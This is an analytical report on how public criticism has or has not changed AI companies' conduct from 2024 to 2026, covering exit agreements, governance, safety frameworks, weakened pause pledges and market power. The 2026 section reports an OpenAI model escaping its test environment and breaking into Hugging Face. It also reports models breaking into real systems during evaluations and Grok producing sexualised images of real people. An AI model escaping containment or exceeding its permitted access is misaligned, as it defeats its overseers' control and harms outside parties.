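On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism and promised to remove it from future exit papers. The main exception was people whose clause was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

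The best alternative explanation is that OpenAI was already fixing the problem. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. That may be true, but former staff heard nothing that month, then received a release within six days of the first report. No regulator had stepped in either, since the whistleblowers' letter to the head of the SEC came in July.

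The publicity probably worked through OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg reports that employees had been raising concerns since the first Vox story. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had resigned that week, complaining publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI was competing for a small number of researchers, who could all imagine leaving one day and receiving the same papers. The fix was also easy, since OpenAI gave up only a threat if it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

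The change has largely lasted, with limits. Former staff still had to keep confidential information secret, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests this is one reason the open letter of June 2024 contained so few specific allegations. OpenAI also still controlled who could take part in its share sales, which mattered because equity is worth little if nobody can sell it. That June, after CNBC reported on the issue, OpenAI promised to treat current and former staff alike.

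Former staff have since criticised the company openly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a court for permission to file a brief against its restructuring. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, a rival, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the exit agreements, according to Fortune (2025). The 2024 concession may have made this kind of criticism easier, in which case OpenAI gave up more than it seemed to at the time.

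### OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board controlled the business that grew out of it. In December 2024 the company proposed turning that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have owned shares but lost control. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

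Opponents had campaigned hard in between. In a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former employees accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, Fortune reported. More than 30 people, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*, and a coalition of Californian charities objected.

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said the board decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The talks with the attorneys general probably mattered more, because both officials supervise charities and either could have gone to court to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general had told the court in Musk's case in December 2024 that a review was under way, well before the open letter. OpenAI was also in a hurry. A long fight with two states would have been very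 expensive, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut a large planned investment if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

The campaign's influence is hard to separate from that of the attorneys general, since the open letter was addressed to them. Critics gave the officials legal arguments, insider testimony and some assurance of voter support. But without the attorneys general, OpenAI could probably have waited for the complaints to die down.

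The reversal was also partial. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but dropped the cap on investors' returns, which was meant to send any enormous profits to the nonprofit. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the nonprofit held about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. The two boards have mostly the same members, so it is unclear how often the nonprofit would overrule the business. In June 2025, two watchdog groups were still asking for governance reforms in a report called "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) describes.

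### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House a public report on every significant new model. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available. Fortune and others reported that Google appeared to have broken its promise. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

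General availability came only in June, so Google published the card about two months before it had said it would. Criticism is a plausible reason, but Google had also begun selling access to a preview version in early April and may have decided that paying customers needed the document.

The best-known protest came too late to have caused any of this. TIME reported on 29 August that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to define when a model counts as deployed and to commit to a timetable for future safety reports. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and made no visible concession. That November it published a model card alongside Gemini 3 Pro, as the signatories had wanted, but it would have needed one for business customers anyway.

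xAI was slower. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May. The Midas Project pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported it within days. Anybody could understand the failure and check it against a calendar, and a finished framework would have cost little to write, but xAI published one only on 20 August, 102 days late.

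By then xAI had a stronger reason than embarrassment to publish a framework, because at the end of July it had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires one. Researchers at rival companies had also criticised xAI that month for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and it published the card on the same day as the framework. Either the EU commitment or this criticism could explain the timing, but the original story about the missed deadline had no visible effect for three months.

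### Grok's sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. The results appeared in public replies, so people could see the problem without a leak or an expert. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

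On 9 January 2026, about a week after the first wide news coverage, the company limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister called this insulting to victims because it turned an unlawful service into a premium one. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, and that X would block such images where they are illegal.

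Governments and regulators also acted between those dates. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British regulator that can fine a platform up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another investigation on the day of the second change. Public anger alone may have been enough for only the first, weaker change, with government pressure needed for the second. But officials were already making threats before 9 January, so the effects of the two can't be clearly separated.

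The fix was also incomplete, because restricting Grok's public account removed the most visible images but left much of its ability to produce them. After the second announcement, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person did not consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

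On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic at first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). By Monday the company had promised to rewrite part of it.

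Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

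Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that courts would owe no deference to either the evaluators or the department. A judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was "viscerally angry" about the draft, pointed out that it did not also tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did say the draft had good provisions on company security.

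Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then conceded in a statement that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the statement. Cimino's only firm promise was that new wording would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. Cimino accepted that there was something to discuss about the burden of proof and the size of the risk, and offered further dialogue.

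The evidence that criticism caused the promise is strong in this case. Cimino organised the statement around the main criticisms, and nothing else is known to have changed over that weekend. The concession also required very little of Anthropic, since it concerned a few passages in a non-binding discussion draft. Cimino presented it as bringing the text closer to what Anthropic had always meant. That may be true of the drafting, but it doesn't explain why the company had defended the same text days earlier.

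Anthropic's position moved further in November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the principles would let government block even an internal training run, and that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed on most subjects. This differs greatly from the leaked draft. But Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, which made a strict law more likely whatever Anthropic wanted. Cimino had also said in October that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not yet ready to put into a bill. Principles are easier to endorse than legal text, so the rewritten wording will be a better test of Anthropic's position.

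### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then slowed down several times:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
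| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra, a coming model, that fell short of stricter security rules | It could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Both of the above |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
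| 18 November | Published revised safety rules | Lessons from the incidents |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour.)

The public record does not show that publicity caused any of these pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August measures to the break-in, Astra and rapid progress in its research, and does not mention criticism. These reasons are enough to explain the measures. A company whose model has just attacked another firm has to worry about lawsuits and about what the next model might do, even if the press never reports the attack.

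The pauses were also far more expensive than a new contract or a model card. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the model use it covered. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. If publicity caused these changes, it had a much larger effect here than in any of the other cases.

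OpenAI was under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes increased scrutiny of all the leading developers, and members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on Rep. Lieu's office website. OpenAI told Axios that its measures were part of a broader tightening as models grew more capable, and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

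Reputation seems to have influenced how OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra's release. The company gave the story to Axios first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes, and briefed reporters on the later measures. Altman presented the slowdown as a promise kept, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outran safety. Reputation may also have influenced the decision itself, because OpenAI had published its danger thresholds years earlier and would have looked bad if it had ignored the first model that might cross the highest one.

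Anthropic responded differently to similar publicity. After finding that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, it said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two companies had different models and perhaps different safeguards, but bad publicity about escaped models was clearly not enough to make every developer stop.

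The September pause is the hardest to credit to the press. It began nine days before the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the pause about seven weeks after it ended, so critics could hardly have demanded or praised it at the time. Jacob Coxon's public warning in early September did come before the pause, and worried colleagues may have pressed for caution inside the company. Only internal records or testimony from the people who made the decision could show whether they did.

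### Which criticism works

The comparison below leaves out the 2026 pauses. Its entries are judgements, and "none visible" means only that no public record of staff anger stands out.

| Case | Time to first response | Cheap to fix? | Easy to understand? | Staff anger | Regulator close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 6 days | Yes | Yes | Strong | No |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Over 4 months | No | Partly | Former staff | Yes |
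| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | 22 days after release | Yes | Yes | None visible | No |
| xAI's safety framework | 102 days after the deadline | Yes | Yes | None visible | Yes, by the end |
| Grok's images | About a week | Partly | Yes | None visible | Yes |
| Anthropic's bill | 3 days | Yes | No | None visible | No |

The most consistent feature of these changes is that the companies gave up little by making them. The deterrence condition given at the start, p × a × L > g, helps explain why. Once the conduct is public, p is 1, and the company only has to compare the loss its audiences will impose with what it would lose by changing. If it would lose almost nothing, even mild disapproval is enough. The one change in the table that clearly required a company to give up a lot, keeping OpenAI's nonprofit in control, needed two officials who could have gone to court.

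But an easy fix isn't always a quick one, as xAI's framework shows, and a fault that everyone can understand isn't always fixed quickly either. Criticism of Anthropic's bill got the fastest response, though the bill was a technical legal text that few members of the public will read. The critics were safety researchers, lawyers and policy advocates whose good opinion Anthropic has cultivated for years, and who talk to the congressional offices it was trying to persuade. OpenAI likewise moved within days when the people offended were its own staff. xAI had no comparable audience for its missed deadline, and it moved faster over Grok's images, when governments had begun to act.

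The most important factor seems to be whether the critics have something the company needs. This explanation fits all six cases reasonably well, but six cases are too few to separate it from the other explanations. The two fastest responses also came from companies that advertise a public mission, so they may have been reacting to the appearance of hypocrisy.

### Missing cases

All these cases are famous partly because something changed, which makes criticism look more effective than it is. Suppose critics run 50 campaigns and 10 succeed, and people remember all 10 successes but only 8 of the 40 failures. A researcher who collects the remembered cases will find a success rate of 56 per cent (10 of 18), when the true rate is 20 per cent. The British parliamentarians' letter failed but is remembered because 60 of them signed it and TIME covered it. The researcher would miss a complaint by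 a small watchdog that no newspaper covered.

Deterrence causes the opposite error, because when managers drop a plan for fear of bad headlines, there is no scandal or reversal to count. If the same example also included 30 plans abandoned this way, fear of criticism would have changed 40 of 80 decisions, or half.

Amodei describes a quiet form of pressure on other AI companies. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is a chief executive's account of why his own company's strategy works, and he names no rival or practice that outsiders could check.

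Researchers could reduce the first error by choosing their cases before they know the results. For example, they could take every reform that "The OpenAI Files" requested in June 2025 and check on each one a year or two later, whether or not it had made the news. Quiet deterrence is harder to study from outside. Lawsuits may offer the best chance, since they sometimes force companies to hand over memos in which someone opposed a plan because of how it would look.

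## Why did public scrutiny not stop companies weakening their safety pledges?

Scrutiny probably failed because all the leading companies weakened their pledges, which left critics with no stricter company to prefer. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a stated danger level, according to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. These four had the index's best grades for safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their promises in published documents, so the public could see the changes without a leak. The four companies' retreat is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that concern for reputation restrains AI companies.

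### Old and new wording

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with the 2026 version, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required security | On its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
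| OpenAI, on releasing a model | Only models that score "medium" or below for risk, after safeguards | Models of "High" capability too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, on developing a model | Only models that score "high" or below, after safeguards | At "Critical" capability, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's new policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model either if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker. It promises no delay if a less careful competitor is level with it or ahead, which is the situation critics worry about most.

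The change also lowered at least one standard. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a model that could substantially help a state's biological weapons programme would need a new, higher level of safeguards. For a similar danger, it now promises protections "at least as strong as" its existing ones, and lists the higher level of security among its recommendations for the industry.

The old promise was weaker than it looked, however, because a footnote in the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 made this exception central to the policy.

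OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. It may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model of high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

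Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about OpenAI's rewrite. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch's blog, called the new version "clearly better" than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The move from "medium" to "High" is smaller than it sounds, because the old scale measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new one measures what a model can do before them. OpenAI more clearly weakened the framework when it removed persuasion from the dangers tracked, though it said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

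There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta. One of the index's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. Other parts of Google DeepMind's framework have improved. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a stricter security standard in the April 2026 version, but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited. Google DeepMind published that version without a press release, unlike the previous three.

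Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments "without clear justification". They point out that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a retreat from a sensible adjustment. Anthropic keeps old versions of its commitments online and explained its reasons at length, so this criticism fits it least and its retreat was the easiest to document.

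### Bans on military use

The same four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also gradually gave up their policies against military use between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were doing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, commented on the change in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

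Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract to keep its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but these limits are much narrower than a ban on military use. Reporters asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

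The index included military use as an indicator for the first time in 2026, but its reviewers explicitly counted it against only Anthropic. Anthropic had moved into national security work early, so the reviewers may have had more to judge. The other three companies had dropped similar bans, apparently without losing marks for it.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic gave the fullest defence of its change, and some of it is persuasive. Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Evidence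 like this is unlikely to persuade a rival or a government to stop.

Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that described protecting models from theft by the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that admitting the problem was more honest than defining its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply.

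Anthropic's central argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused may lose its ability to do useful safety research. OpenAI's exception rests on the similar reasoning that its own precautions can do less to reduce the total risk once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards. Both companies also describe their frameworks as living documents, which is reasonable, since Anthropic wrote its first one when language models were little more than chatbots.

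But ambiguous thresholds are a better reason to rewrite the thresholds than to drop the commitment to pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and it reports that the cost was reasonable. The index's reviewers want Anthropic to replace vague thresholds with numerical ones and restore the pause commitment.

Anthropic itself acknowledges a weakness in the argument about rivals. It wrote that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to. Each company also decides whether its rivals are close enough, or careless enough, to excuse weakening its own pledge. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer would limit this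 decline, but the least careful developer would still determine how far standards could fall.

Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute. The companies' policies do not go that far. OpenAI may not use its exception if that would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and Anthropic must publish its reasons for thinking that a model's benefits justify its risks. But outsiders have little power to challenge either company's judgement.

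GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty is right if Anthropic would have broken its promise anyway. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have, and leaving the promise in force would at least have made breaking it more embarrassing.

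### How a joint retreat weakens the threat

The threat of a bad reputation deters a company from breaking a promise when p × a × L > g, where p is the chance that people find out, L is the threatened loss, a is the share of that loss that audiences impose, and g is the gain from breaking the promise. When a company publishes its own retreat, p is 1. The threat can work against one company and fail against several because a and g change when several companies are involved.

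Suppose that two invented developers, Alder and Birch, have each promised to pause. A company that breaks its promise would lose $1 billion if all its disapproving customers, staff and investors left. If its rival is still keeping the promise, these people have somewhere better to go, and the company loses $400 million. If the rival has already dropped its promise, leaving achieves little, and the company loses only $100 million. In both cases, the company earns $300 million by selling its new model sooner. If its rival is no longer willing to pause, it also avoids losing $300 million in sales to that rival.

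| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival has dropped its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of reputation (p × a × L) | $400 million | $100 million |
| Gain from breaking the promise (g) | $300 million | $600 million |
| Choice of a company that cares only about money | Keep it | Break it |

At first both companies keep their promises. Then impatient investors temporarily raise Alder's gain to $450 million, and Alder drops its promise. The figures in the right-hand column now apply to Birch, because its rival has dropped its promise, so Birch drops its own. When Alder's investors calm down, Alder still doesn't restore its promise, because the right-hand column now applies to Alder too. To make either company restore its promise alone, audiences would have to impose more than 60 per cent of the threatened loss, six times as much as they do.

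But if both companies restored their promises at once, both promises would hold again. Real companies have said they want something like this. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, did so together on verifiable terms. Companies trapped in the right-hand column would make such an offer sincerely, but a company might also make it to get credit for supporting a pause it never expected to happen.

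If overtaking a paused rival were worth more than $400 million in the example, neither promise would hold even at the start, and the companies would need outside enforcement. The real sequence fits the example fairly well, since OpenAI adopted its exception ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. But Anthropic did not name OpenAI's exception as a reason, and both companies may have been responding to the same competition.

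### What the retreat cost

The most visible consequence was bad publicity. Axios put the retreat in the headline of its report on the July index, but noted that several reviewers are advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had softened its promise to pause. The same article reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, though another found the company's warnings credible. The investors who wanted him to talk less may not have seen a weaker pledge as a loss.

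Weakening a pledge had little effect on a company's grades. Anthropic's overall score hardly moved between December 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI's had risen sharply in the first edition published after it added its exception for rivals, and Meta's rose in the same edition in which a reviewer noted its backsliding. All these scores also reflected other evidence, so they do not show that the reviewers were indifferent. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

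Losses of staff and customers are much harder to trace to a weakened pledge, because people who resign or cancel a contract seldom give a single reason. The public warnings by Jacob Coxon and David Robinson in autumn 2026 were not about a particular change of wording. Customers also saw little change, because a promise to pause concerns models that do not exist yet, and the product they were paying for stayed the same. Investors do not seem to have been put off, since Anthropic was still planning for a very high valuation that autumn.

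Criticism brought one small change. After readers found the new policy unclear, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but noted that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contains the appendix on competitors.

### Still in first place

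Anthropic had the highest grade in the index both before and after it weakened its pause commitment. One broken promise is very unlikely to change the ranking, because safety frameworks are only one of six equally weighted domains. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points overall, so it would have lost first place through that domain alone only if its score there had fallen by about 2.3 points (6 × 0.38), from a B- to an F.

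The reviewers apply absolute standards and gave Anthropic only a C+, so this is not quite grading on a curve. They could also reasonably have thought that additions to Anthropic's new policy made up for part of the loss. The company now promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress against them.

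Many people remember a ranking better than a score. A recruit who used the ranking to find the most careful developer would have chosen Anthropic in both December and July. That choice would have been right both times, since the other companies had also weakened their pledges, but the ranking doesn't show that the best available choice has become less safe. An index could show this by separately listing the promises each company has withdrawn since the last edition, so that strong marks for research or transparency could not offset them.

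### Do penalties for broken promises discourage promises?

Anthropic attracted criticism partly because it had made a specific promise that people could compare with its replacement. Mistral and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, so they had no pause commitment in a framework to weaken. If critics punish only broken promises, a cautious executive may decide it is safer not to make any.

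Suppose a promise to pause brings a company goodwill worth $50 million from recruits and customers, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will later break it. If breaking the promise costs $100 million, the expected penalty is $30 million, and the promise is worth making. If harsher criticism doubles that cost, the expected penalty rises to $60 million, and the company does not make the promise. Harsher criticism might also make the company more careful. If the chance of a breach fell to 20 per cent, the expected penalty would be $40 million, and the promise would again be worth making.

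Some of the new language fits this worry. Anthropic calls its listed safety targets "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. California's SB 53 could strengthen the incentive to be vague, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate. Still, companies had other reasons to be vague, including uncertainty about what future models will be able to do.

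Graders can reduce the problem by also penalising companies that promise nothing. In the example with harsher critics, the promise costs the company $10 million on average. If silence cost it $20 million through lower grades and lost recruits, it would still make the promise. The AI Safety Index already works partly this way, since DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for safety frameworks.

Firm promises seem worth protecting. OpenAI's 2025 framework still required it to halt development of a model with critical capabilities, and this requirement may have contributed, along with the Hugging Face break-in, to the pauses of August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The halt was only partial, because OpenAI let some training of its Astra model continue where it met new security requirements.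 But a promise to "consider" pausing would have given staff and outsiders much less to hold the company to.

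## Does reputation lose its force when a company becomes dominant?

When the leading developers all weakened their pledges, people who disapproved had no stricter company to turn to. A dominant company can put its critics in that position by itself, because its customers, staff or suppliers have few acceptable alternatives. Dominance seems to weaken the force of reputation, but mainly with customers and advertisers. A dominant company has more trouble ignoring researchers who can easily find another job and legislators who answer to voters.

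### The argument step by step

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Cancelling a subscription is exit, and signing a petition is voice. The argument about dominance is that both weaken once a company is dominant, so the expected loss from breaking a promise, p × a × L, no longer exceeds the gain, g.

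| Step | Term that changes |
|---|---|
| People restrain a company by leaving it or by objecting. | Both determine a, the share of the threatened loss that they impose. |
| A dominant company leaves them few alternatives, so fewer leave. | a falls. |
| Those who stay depend on the company, so they object less. | a falls further, and so does p, the chance of exposure, if insiders and business partners keep quiet. |
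| Misconduct therefore costs the company less. | A breach that used to be unprofitable may now pay. |

Hirschman's own work casts doubt on the claim that dependent people object less. People who cannot leave can only complain, which Hirschman called "voice", so they may complain more. Easy exit can even protect a bad organisation by removing its critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which continued to perform poorly despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers who would have complained most had switched to road transport.

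The argument also leaves out the fall in g when a company becomes dominant. A company with no close rival gains less by skipping a test, because nobody is about to overtake it. This would apply only to a developer with a secure lead, and the leading AI companies still describe themselves as competing closely.

### Customers

Users who leave an AI assistant can lose their conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent, Google's Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent deliberately used different ones for different tasks. Some users have little choice, since employers or schools provide 72 per cent of the paid plans for Microsoft's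 Copilot.

A careful company's good reputation also does not reach everyone. Of the people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41 per cent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. For ChatGPT, the figure among non-users was 54 per cent. Zou concludes that newer companies earn trust through use, but people who already trust Claude are also more likely to try it, which would explain part of the gap between its users and non-users.

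Customers' willingness to leave was tested publicly at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic declined a partnership with the Pentagon and OpenAI announced one. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. On Saturday 28 February, American users uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Over the four days to 3 March, the rate was three times the recent average, so the extra uninstalls equalled about eight ordinary days' worth. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US app store, from 124th a month earlier.

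| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads on 28 February, compared with the day before | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users on 28 February, compared with the day before | −13% | +5% |
| Global daily users on 2 March, compared with the day before | +3% | +10% |
| Monthly users, end of May | 1.1 billion | 245 million |
| Rank among the world's apps by revenue, July to September | 1st | 8th |

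The user totals for May are from Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The revenue ranks are from 吳's *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

The move affected Claude much more than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large, so if 1 per cent of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 per cent. Quartz reported that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60 per cent since the start of the year and its paid subscriptions had more than doubled. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level.

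ChatGPT was already losing market share before the Pentagon dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that its share of the app market fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year later. But it was still gaining users, and in May it became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower (2026). These two trends make it hard to tell from later figures how long the boycott's effect lasted.

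YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used subscription receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4 per cent of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5 per cent of those who had also paid for Claude. A quarter of the people who had paid for both were now paying only for Claude, and 5 per cent only for ChatGPT. This fits the claim that people with an alternative leave more readily, but the figures don't show why anyone cancelled, and people who paid for both may have been less satisfied with ChatGPT to begin with.

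Leaving ChatGPT was easy. It had capable rivals, switching cost nothing for people on free plans, and Anthropic had recently added a feature for importing another assistant's memory. If so few people left when leaving was this easy, a company with no good rival would probably lose even fewer.

But dependent customers sometimes do protest. *Keep4o* was a movement of ChatGPT users who opposed the retirement of GPT-4o, a model many had become attached to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed 57,419 posts from the movement and found that nearly half made an explicit demand, such as restoring access or letting users choose their model. These users objected because they had no substitute, much as Hirschman would have expected. But they wanted to keep a product, and the same users might accept a skipped safety test, or even protest if a company withdrew a model because it was dangerous.

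### Advertisers

In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped buying advertisements on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech. They included some of the world's best-known brands, but Facebook had more than nine million advertisers. Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) explained that most of Facebook's income came from small businesses.

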